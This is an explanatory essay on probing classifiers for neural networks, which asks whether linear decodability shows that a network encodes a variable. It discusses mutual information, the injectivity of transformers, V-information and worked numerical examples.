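# Whether Linear Decodability Shows That a Neural Network Encodes a Variable

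## Probes and the different meanings of "encodes"

Probing is a method for studying what happens inside a neural network. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes between input and output as it processes many inputs, then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers. When the probe predicts well, papers usually report that the network "encodes" or "represents" the property, or that the information "is there". These phrases can mean quite different things, and a good probe score supports some of those meanings far better than others.

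### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes on the new list. These numbers are called activations. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list for each token position at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position. In Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized language model from 2023, that vector has 4,096 entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research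 on network internals, gives the full arithmetic for transformers.

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a given layer and position. A variable is a property of the input or situation that has a value for each example, such as a word's part of speech, a person's year of birth, or whether a photograph contains a lion. Training adjusts the weights to produce good outputs, and the activations in the middle layers are a by-product whose entries nobody has assigned meanings to. Researchers use probes because they can't interpret a vector of, say, 4,096 unlabelled numbers by eye.

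### Building a probe

Suppose a language model has learned only to predict the next word, and a researcher wants to know whether its fifth layer separates nouns from verbs. She collects sentences in which linguists have already labelled every word, runs them through the model, and saves the fifth-layer vector h for each word next to its label. The model stays frozen throughout: its weights do not change, and no error signal flows back into it from the probe. She then fits a matrix W and a vector b in the formula

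softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row for each class. Multiplying a row by h and adding the matching entry of b gives that class's score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and "walk" in "a long walk" has h = (2, −1). Suppose also that the noun row of W is (0.5, −0.5), the verb row is (0, 0.5), and b is zero. The noun score is then 1.5 and the verb score is −0.5, and the softmax gives a probability of 0.88 for noun and 0.12 for verb. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. "Walk" is a noun in this phrase, so the loss is 0.13. It would be 2.13 if the label were "verb". Fitting the probe means adjusting W and b to minimize the average loss over all the training words. The same word gets a different vector in "they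 walk home" because the model mixes in the surrounding words, so the probe has a chance of telling the two uses apart.

The two scores are equal wherever the second number is half the first. These points form a straight line, with predicted nouns on one side and predicted verbs on the other. In 4,096 dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary of 4,095 dimensions. A linear probe can only separate classes with flat boundaries like these. For a numerical variable such as a birth year, the researcher drops the softmax, uses Wh + b as the prediction, and minimises the squared error.

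Finally, she tests the probe on words she kept out of the fitting. The variable is linearly decodable if the probe succeeds on these held-out words. Success on the training words is almost worthless as evidence, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples can fit labels that have nothing to do with the vectors.

Even then, the score depends on more than the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes it as a function of the network, the data used to train the network, the probe, and the labelled data used for the probe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, similarly argue that the claim that a network represents a variable linearly has no definite content unless it specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact variable and the data.

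### Accuracy, R-squared and bits

A probe's accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which its most probable class is the correct one. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the words in the test set are nouns, a "probe" that labels every word a noun scores nearly as high without using the representation.

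For numerical variables, the usual score is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variable's variance. If birth years in the test set have a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 years) and the probe's mean squared error is 100, R-squared is 0.75. Always guessing the average year gives a score of zero, and a probe that does worse than that on the test set gets a negative score.

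The remaining two quantities come from information theory and do not depend on any probe. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy of the label is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

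I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Suppose a label has two equally likely values. After seeing a word's representation, an ideal observer is always 90% sure of the label, and is right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The representation therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label, out of a maximum of 1.

The definition of mutual information puts no limit on how much computation the ideal observer in that example can use, whereas a linear probe can use very little. But a probe's average loss, in bits, cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains for the ideal observer (sampling error aside), so the variable's entropy minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A held-out loss of 0.6 bits on the noun-or-verb task would show that at least 0.4 bits are present. The true figure could be higher, since a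 better probe might find more.

### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

According to Belinkov, researchers were training classifiers on word vectors by 2015 and on the internal representations of a translation system by 2016. The name "probe" and the comparison to a thermometer come from computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer of an image network and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without disturbing anything. They liked linear classifiers partly because fitting one with cross-entropy is a convex problem. The fit cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum, so a poor result is less likely to be caused by the probe itself. Much of the later argument about probes arises because a probe, unlike a thermometer, has to learn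 from labelled examples what it is measuring.

Alain and Bengio asked what a deep network's layers are for if they cannot add information about the input. Suppose a network must say whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. The answer is at most one bit, which the photograph already contains. The data-processing inequality implies that later layers cannot add to this information, because they compute on earlier ones. Alain and Bengio printed a picture of a lion beside a hex dump, the raw bytes of an image file written as rows of digits and letters. They said the dump contains more information than the picture, but a person facing the lion could use only the picture in time to survive. They concluded that a deep network puts information into a computationally convenient form, which is a separate matter from the amount of information.

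Their best-known measurement fits this reading. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 successive blocks of layers, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A linear probe for the class had an error rate of 0.99 on the input, hardly better than guessing. The error was 0.94 after the first block, 0.77 after the eighth, 0.51 after the thirteenth, and 0.31 after the last. It fell at almost every block, although the training objective has no term for linear separability in the middle of the network.

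Some of that fall may come from the set-up. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged or otherwise pooled each channel of a layer (one map of values across the image) down to a single number. The input has three channels, one per colour, so a probe on the pooled input would have had only three numbers to use, compared with 2,048 in the last blocks. At least part of the fall looks real, though, because the error also drops between blocks with equal numbers of channels, from 0.77 to 0.51 across those with 1,024 and from 0.41 to 0.31 across those with 2,048.

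In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a simple network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when all its weights were still random. Probe error still fell from 8% to 2% going up through the layers. A fall in probe error therefore does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

Alain and Bengio's choice of variable also matters. ResNet-50 is trained to output the class of an image, so few people would doubt that its last layers hold the class and act on it. Linguists soon used the same method to look for variables that no one had trained the network to output, such as parts of speech and verb tense. For those variables, the probe's score is the only evidence that the network encodes them. Alain and Bengio had themselves suggested using other sets of labels, and they described a probe as a way of asking whether a part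 of the model holds any information about a given factor. Their lion example implies that a linear probe tests something narrower, which is whether a linear classifier can extract that information. A linear probe would fail on the hex dump of the lion image, even though the dump still contains the information that the image shows a lion.

### Five claims behind one word

Belinkov found that early probing papers often described the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations without defining these terms. "Encodes" is also often left undefined, and a statement that a network encodes X may mean any of five things.

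1. The information is present: the mutual information between the representation and X is above zero. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take measuring this quantity to be the natural goal of probing. For an example, let a representation have two entries, each 1 or −1 and all four combinations equally common, and let a word be a noun when the entries match and a verb when they differ. The vector settles the label completely, so it carries the full bit. Yet no straight line separates the two classes, and the linear probe with the lowest loss can only say "fifty-fifty" every time.

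2. A linear reader can get it: some W and b predict X well on new examples. This is linear decodability itself, and it can turn on how one words the variable. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers asked instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

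3. It is easy to learn: a probe needs little data, or little capacity, to predict X. Imagine two layers from which linear probes both end up at 95% accuracy on nouns and verbs, one after 200 labelled words and the other after 20,000. Final accuracy cannot tell these layers apart, though most people would want to say that the first makes the distinction more plainly.

4. It organises the representation: differences in X account for much of the variation among the vectors. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed points with two hidden coordinates through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates with an R-squared near 1. In the other direction, the coordinates linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in the wide networks' activations. The rest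 was curvature that the probe ignored.

5. The network uses it: the output depends on the value of X as the representation carries it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ordinary least-squares probe read off the probability of each state almost perfectly on held-out sequences. Pushing the activations along the directions it had found, by amounts that should have shifted the prediction, did virtually nothing to the output.

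Authors disagree about which of these claims "encodes" should refer to. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing classifiers, uses "encodes" only for the first claim and has separate names for the second and fifth. Philosophers of science have tended to require more. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform its task. On her account, a variable that is present in the activations but unused is not represented.

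The claims also do not form a hierarchy in which each one implies those below it, because a network can use a variable that the best linear probe cannot find. In the matching-signs example, a later layer could compute whether the entries match and use the result to choose the next word.

A paper can move from one of these claims to another in about a sentence. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes to predict the positions of objects from a language model's activations. It first treats high linear-probe performance as a sign that spatial information is "linearly encoded", which is reasonable if that means the second claim. It then adds that linear probes also recover the structure of the representation, which is much closer to the fourth claim. The following sections test the step from linear decodability to each of the other claims, beginning with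 an argument that, if sound, would make the presence of information too trivial to be worth reporting.

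## The argument that lossless layers make decoding trivial

Alain and Bengio pointed out that a layer cannot add to the information in a network's input. In 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, added that a layer normally doesn't lose any information either. If both points hold, a network's activations carry exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. A researcher could then determine whether the information is present without training a probe.

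The network in their paper was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the words before and after it. Let S be the sentence, BERT(S) the list of vectors for its words, and T a property such as the part of speech of one of the words.

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the vectors and T.
2. BERT is injective, so different sentences always get different vectors.
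3. Computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. This is the data-processing inequality.
4. So I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)), whatever T is.

If BERT is injective, the equation follows from the data-processing inequality, which is a theorem. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires disputing either that BERT is injective or that probing estimates mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues wrote that, under this definition of probing, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical".

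### Why an injective map loses no information

Let R = f(S) be the representation that a network f computes from a sentence S.

1. H(T | S) = H(T | S, R). Anyone who has the sentence can compute R, so receiving R as well changes nothing.
2. H(T | S, R) ≤ H(T | R). Extra knowledge cannot raise an ideal observer's average uncertainty, so taking the sentence away cannot lower it.
3. Together these give H(T | S) ≤ H(T | R). Subtracting each side from H(T) turns the inequality round: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). This is the data-processing inequality for a network without randomness.
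4. If f is injective, only one sentence could have produced any given R. So there is a function g that looks that sentence up, and g(R) = S. Applying the inequality to g, with R as the data and S as the result, gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
5. Both inequalities can hold only if I(T; S) = I(T; R).

Suppose a language has four equally common sentences, and "walk" is a noun in two of them and a verb in the other two. The sentence determines the label, so the mutual information between them, I(T; S), is 1 bit. If a network gives each sentence its own vector, an observer with a list of the four vectors can look up the sentence and then the label, so the vectors also carry 1 bit about the label. If the network gives one noun sentence and one verb sentence the same vector, the observer sees that vector half the time and can then only guess the label. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so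 the vectors carry only half a bit about the label. Giving the two noun sentences the same vector instead would lose information about the sentence but none about the label.

The proof assumes only that f is injective, so BERT, a copy of BERT with random weights (if that is also injective), and a plain text file of the sentence all get the same score. The proof also applies to any T, including whether the number of letters in the sentence is prime.

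### Control functions and gain

Mutual information needs a baseline, just as accuracy does. Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which strip a representation of some information so that researchers can measure what the rest is worth. They concentrated on stripping out context. If every vector is unique, some function maps each vector back to the word that produced it. A lookup table can then replace the word with a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. Calling the whole operation c, they defined the gain as

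gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) appears in both mutual information terms and cancels. Because c is applied to R, the data-processing inequality implies that the gain is never negative.

With perfect probes, the result of this formula does not depend on BERT. I(T; R) equals I(T; S) by the theorem, and I(T; c(R)) equals I(T; W), where W is the word on its own, if the table has a different vector for each word. The gain is then I(T; S | W), the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label once the word is known. Suppose that 10% of the words in a text are like "walk", equally often noun and verb but always clear in context, and that each of the others has only one possible label. The gain is 0.1 bits for BERT or any other lossless encoding. It measures how ambiguous the language's words are, which is why Pimentel and colleagues concluded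 that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, using texts that linguists had annotated. The two tasks were to predict parts of speech and dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. One control replaced BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word a single vector learned from a large body of text. The other used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word.

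They wanted the strongest probes they could train, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound on the mutual information. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks of varying size, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its test loss. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about part of speech and the estimated gains over fastText, in bits.

| Language | Training words | Part of speech: left with BERT | Part of speech: left with fastText | Part of speech: gain | Dependency label: gain |
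|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
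| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

(Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference of the two columns because of rounding.)

For part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. For dependency labels, it did better in all eleven, and the largest gain was 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

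That 12% is a share of the label's total entropy, which is 4.48 bits in English, and the word alone already removes most of it. About 1.00 bit of uncertainty remained after fastText, and 0.45 after BERT. BERT's gain looks much larger as a share of the uncertainty that remained after fastText, because it removed more than half of it.

The negative estimates look like violations of the data-processing inequality, but they come from imperfect probes. A probe's loss is the ideal observer's remaining uncertainty plus a shortfall, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. So

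estimated gain = true gain + shortfall of the fastText probe − shortfall of the BERT probe

and the estimate is negative whenever the BERT probe's shortfall is large enough. Take Turkish. If BERT's vectors determine the word, an ideal observer with those vectors has at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty left, since a real probe reached 0.23 from the word's fastText vector alone. The BERT probe's loss was 0.36. At least 0.13 bits of that (sampling error aside) must be information that was present and that the best of 50 neural networks failed to extract from nearly 38,000 training words.

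### Whether transformers are injective

Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption of injectivity by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so they judged the chance of two sentences sharing a vector to be infinitely small. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that a network gives each sentence its own.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The proof relies on real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, near any point, it equals a power series, which is a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Exponentials, sines and ordinary polynomials all qualify. It follows that if a real-analytic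 function is zero throughout a region, however small, it is zero everywhere.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight w and maps one prompt to w and another to w². The outputs are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either. If the outputs are instead max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), both are zero for every negative w, so the prompts collide for half of all random weights, even though there are uncountably many possible outputs. The function max(0, w) has a corner at zero, so it is not analytic.

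In a real transformer, the matrix multiplications, softmax, normalisation steps and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all analytic, so the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. For instance, one attention head can copy the first token on which the prompts differ into the last position. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the weights that give any two of them the same vector still form a set with no volume, and random starting weights avoid that set with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none, so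 the guarantee survives any finite number of training steps.

BERT is not a decoder, so the theorem does not cover it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that transformers with random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely give different inputs different whole-layer activations. Exceptions can be built by hand, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

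Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six existing language models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models. The prompts tested are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so the proof is stronger evidence than the search.

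They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It starts at the first position and tries tokens until one reproduces the vector stored there, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. The gradient of the mismatch indicates which tokens to try early. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

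Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SIPIT code on 100 web-text prompts and also recovered every one correctly. Their own method, which searches through continuous vectors and picks a word only at the end of each search, was less reliable. It recovered 35% of ten-token prompts exactly with a small search budget, 67% with a medium one and 97.5% with a large one. Recovery improved because the method searched more, since the information in GPT-2's vectors stayed the same.

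### Finite precision, noise and single vectors

The injectivity theorem assumes that weights and activations have unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer, but notes that in practice computers store numbers with finite precision, and that the guarantee that training preserves injectivity does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates.

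He also worked out how much disturbance injectivity can withstand. If the two closest vectors in a set of prompts are a distance m apart, disturbances smaller than m/2 can never make two prompts coincide, while slightly larger ones can push those two onto their midpoint. He tested this by rounding the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 8 bits per number he found no collisions among his prompts. With 4 bits, which allow only about 16 values per number, he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored a model's weights in 4 bits. That changes the function the network computes, but does not round its output.)

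Counting the possible vectors gives a firmer limit. The vector at one position in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. The model accepts prompts more than 30 times that long. The limit doesn't apply to a whole layer, which has one vector per token and so grows with the prompt.

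Some collisions occur at much shorter lengths. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved, under an assumption about how the model marks positions, that repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the final vector by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, an open model from 2024, the difference between the final vectors for a run of ones and the same run with one more was near the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. With varied digits, the vectors also drew closer, but much more slowly. If T is the number of ones, the final vector can therefore lose information about T, although T can still be recovered from the whole layer by counting its vectors.

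A more basic limit, unrelated to precision, is that a decoder's vector at a given position determines at most the text up to that position. In "love is blind", the first word is a noun, and in "love your neighbour" it is a verb. BERT computes its vectors from the whole sentence, so its two vectors for "love" can differ. In a decoder they are identical, because each is computed from "love" alone, and even a perfect probe could only guess the part of speech from how often sentences that begin with "love" use it as a noun. Pimentel and colleagues' assumption about individual vectors is therefore reasonable for BERT but false for the models that most researchers now probe.

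None of this weakens the argument much for whole layers. A collision lowers I(T; R) only if the colliding prompts differ in T, and long runs of ones are rare. The information about part of speech in a whole layer is probably so close to that in the text that no probing experiment could detect the difference.

### An image classifier that loses nothing before its last step

If losslessness made every kind of decoding trivial, a linear probe would do equally well at every layer of a lossless network. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that can be used to test this. Every layer before the final projection onto the classes is invertible by design, although many researchers then believed that image classifiers succeed by gradually discarding irrelevant detail.

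Each block receives its input in two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and adds some function of b to a:

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b))

To undo the step, one computes F(b) again and subtracts it. If a is 3, b is 2 and F(2) is 5, the block outputs 2 and 8, and 8 − 5 gives back 3. F does not have to be invertible, so it can contain all the usual layers, including those that replace negative numbers with zero. The i-RevNet moves pixels into extra channels where an ordinary network would drop or merge them to shrink the image.

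The network classified ImageNet photographs about as well as comparable ordinary networks. One version had a top-1 error (the share of photographs whose top-ranked label was wrong) of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but used about seven times as many weights. A smaller version, with 29 million weights, had an error of 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that was not fully invertible. Running the smaller version backwards from its last invertible layer reproduced the photographs with a relative error of about three in a million.

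Jacobsen and colleagues then trained linear classifiers at each depth of the smaller version to distinguish 100 of the classes. Accuracy rose with depth, much as in an ordinary ResNet, and reached just over 77% at the end. The mutual information between layer and class was the same at every depth, so it cannot explain the rise. Some of the improvement may come from averaging each channel over the image, as in Alain and Bengio's set-up, but accuracy rose fastest over the last three layers, after the final increase in the number of channels.

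The same network also preserves some information only faintly. Its input has about 150,000 numbers, but around a typical photograph, 10,000 directions accounted for 97% of the network's response to small changes, measured by summed squares. Exact arithmetic can recover a change in one of the other directions, but a little noise in the last layer could obscure it.

### What follows for a linear probe

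If a layer is injective, a decoder for its activations can recover the sentence that produced them, apply any decoder that predicts T from the sentence, and make the same predictions. The best possible decoder on the layer is therefore exactly as good as the best one on the input. People can label parts of speech from text, so an unrestricted decoder is bound to do well on any lossless encoding of that text, and its success is not evidence about the network.

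The same reasoning fails for a linear probe, because looking up the sentence is almost never a linear operation. In the matching-signs example, where a word is a noun if the two entries of its vector are equal, a linear probe could only guess. Suppose a further layer keeps the first entry and replaces the second with the product of the two. Multiplying the new second entry by the first restores the original vector, so the layer is injective and loses no information. But the second entry is now 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, so a linear probe is always right. The theorem is compatible with both results, so we can't use it to predict whether a linear probe will succeed.

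As with decoders, a lack of limits makes success automatic in some tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm. These tests transplant part of the network's activations from one input to another and check that the output changes as the algorithm would predict. They need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then, under assumptions that include injective layers, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. In their experiments, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With a complex enough map, even language models with random weights, which could not do the task, matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of the tests. Linear maps came close to 100%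 only in a fully trained model.

### Whether probing estimates mutual information

The argument is valid, and its assumption of injectivity is nearly true for whole layers. Its weak premise is that probes are meant to estimate mutual information. Mutual information is the same for BERT, a random network and a text file, whereas researchers trained probes to find differences between such things. There was still a decent case for the premise, because papers routinely described probes as measuring how much information a representation holds, and the standard meaning of that phrase is mutual information. Defining the goal this way also spares researchers an arbitrary choice of probe.

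The eleven-language experiment contains evidence against the premise. A fastText vector and a one-hot vector both identify the word, so they carry equal information about its part of speech (if no two words share a fastText vector). Yet in Tamil, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. There were only 6,329 training words, so many test words were presumably new to the probe. Training teaches the probe nothing about a new word's one-hot vector, whereas a new word's fastText vector resembles those of similar words. The experiment therefore measured how much a learner could extract from a limited number of examples.

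Pimentel and colleagues saw this difficulty and recommended that the field study ease of extraction instead, though they did not define it. A year later, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) pointed out that mutual information describes an observer who already knows the true probabilities. With unlimited data and computation, there would be no reason to use a pretrained network. They replaced this ideal observer with a learner that starts from prior beliefs, updates them on a given set of examples, and is scored on how well it then predicts real data. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the learner's average loss without the representation minus its average loss with it.

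This quantity need not obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer can increase it. It can also be negative. Suppose two coins are independent and fair, but a learner who has seen no tosses believes that they show the same face two times in three. Without seeing the first coin, the learner gives each face of the second a probability of one half and has a loss of 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, the learner has an average loss of 1.085 bits, so the gain is −0.085 bits. When Pimentel and Cotterell applied the measure to language, large representations such as BERT's led to worse predictions than using no representation when labelled examples were very scarce, because the learners overfitted. This definition allows a negative gain like the one for Turkish, which means that, for those probes and that amount of data, BERT's vectors were less useful than fastText's.

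Pimentel moved further from the original premise in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022). The paper still describes the goal of probing as finding out how much information one can extract from a representation, but it measures this as V-information, which counts only what a stated family of predictors can extract.

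## Information that a limited reader can use

If every lossless layer has the same mutual information with a variable, researchers can either give up on probing or stop trying to measure mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took the second option in *Conditional probing*. They wanted a measure that rises when a network does some of the computation that leads from a sentence to, for example, its parts of speech, as BERT does. They built on a measure that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

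### Predictive V-information

Entropy and mutual information describe an ideal observer. Xu and colleagues replace this observer with a reader who must choose a predictor from a stated set V, the predictive family. A predictor f takes a value x and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. V might contain all linear probes with a softmax, all neural networks of a certain size, or all functions whatsoever. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that members of V can approach:

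H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true value y after seeing x. ("Inf" is short for infimum, a lowest value that the losses may only approach.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who sees nothing and has to give the same probabilities every time. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

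In probing, X is the representation and Y is the variable. The held-out loss of a well-trained probe estimates H_V(Y | X), so subtracting that loss from the entropy of Y estimates the V-information. The same subtraction gives only a lower bound on mutual information.

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader always be able to ignore X, a condition they call optional ignorance. A linear probe meets this condition because, with W set to zero, it predicts from b alone. The condition guarantees that V-information is never negative.

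I_V(X → Y) is written with an arrow because, unlike mutual information, it can change when X and Y are swapped. For example, computing the product of two large primes takes one multiplication, but recovering the primes from the product is believed to be far harder. If V contains only fast programs, the primes therefore hold much more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

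### Mutual information and R-squared as special cases

If V contains every function, it contains one that outputs the true probabilities. That predictor matches the ideal observer, so V-information equals mutual information. The best linear predictor usually falls short of the ideal observer, and the shortfall is information that is present but that a linear reader cannot use.

R-squared comes from a different choice of V. For a numerical variable, let each predictor output a bell curve centred on Wx + b with a variance of ½. Minus the natural logarithm of the curve's height at y is

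(y − Wx − b)² + a constant

A reader without X minimizes its average loss by centring the curve on the average of Y. That loss is the variance of Y plus the constant. With X, the average loss is the probe's mean squared error plus the same constant. The V-information is the difference between the two losses, so it equals the variance minus the mean squared error, or R-squared times the variance. In the birth-year example, it is 400 − 100 = 300, and dividing by the variance of 400 gives the R-squared of 0.75. A researcher who reports R-squared from a linear probe is therefore already reporting usable information, as a fraction of the variance, for a reader limited to linear predictions and scored on squared error.

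### Encrypted messages

The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage. Suppose someone intercepts messages encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a secret key to decrypt. With unlimited computation, the interceptor could work out the secret key from the public one, so the encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the topic of each message as the plain text does. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted messages contain almost no usable information about the topic. Decrypting them increases the usable information, even though decryption uses only data the interceptor already had.

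A layer of a network can raise usable information in the same way, provided that it does something the reader cannot do. If applying the layer and then any member of V is always equivalent to applying a single member of V, then any prediction the reader can make from the layer's output can also be made from its input, so the usable information cannot rise. A purely linear layer, for example, never creates linearly usable information, because two linear maps in a row make another linear map. An unlimited reader can compute any layer itself, which is why the data-processing inequality holds for mutual information.

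Xu and colleagues tested the idea on videos of moving digits whose motion was fully predictable. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so they could not use it to tell which frames were close in time. Using V-information with an image-prediction network as the reader, they recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

### XOR in full

The matching-signs example also gives the smallest case of a layer creating usable information. Suppose the label is now "yes" when the two independent entries, a and b, differ. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). The mutual information is still 1 bit.

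A logistic probe is the two-class version of the softmax probe. It computes a score s = ua + vb + c and gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). Its loss is ln(1 + e^−s) when the answer is "yes" and ln(1 + e^s) when it is "no". Both loss functions curve upwards, so the average loss on two examples with the same answer is at least the loss at their average score.

1. The "no" pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have scores u + v + c and −u − v + c. These average to c, so the average loss on them is at least ln(1 + e^c).
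2. The "yes" pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), have scores u − v + c and −u + v + c. These also average to c, so the average loss on them is at least ln(1 + e^−c).
3. Half of all examples are "yes" and half are "no", so the overall loss is at least the average of ln(1 + e^c) and ln(1 + e^−c). That average is smallest at c = 0, where it is ln 2, or exactly 1 bit.

No logistic probe can do better than a coin, so H_V(Y | a, b) is 1 bit and the V-information is zero.

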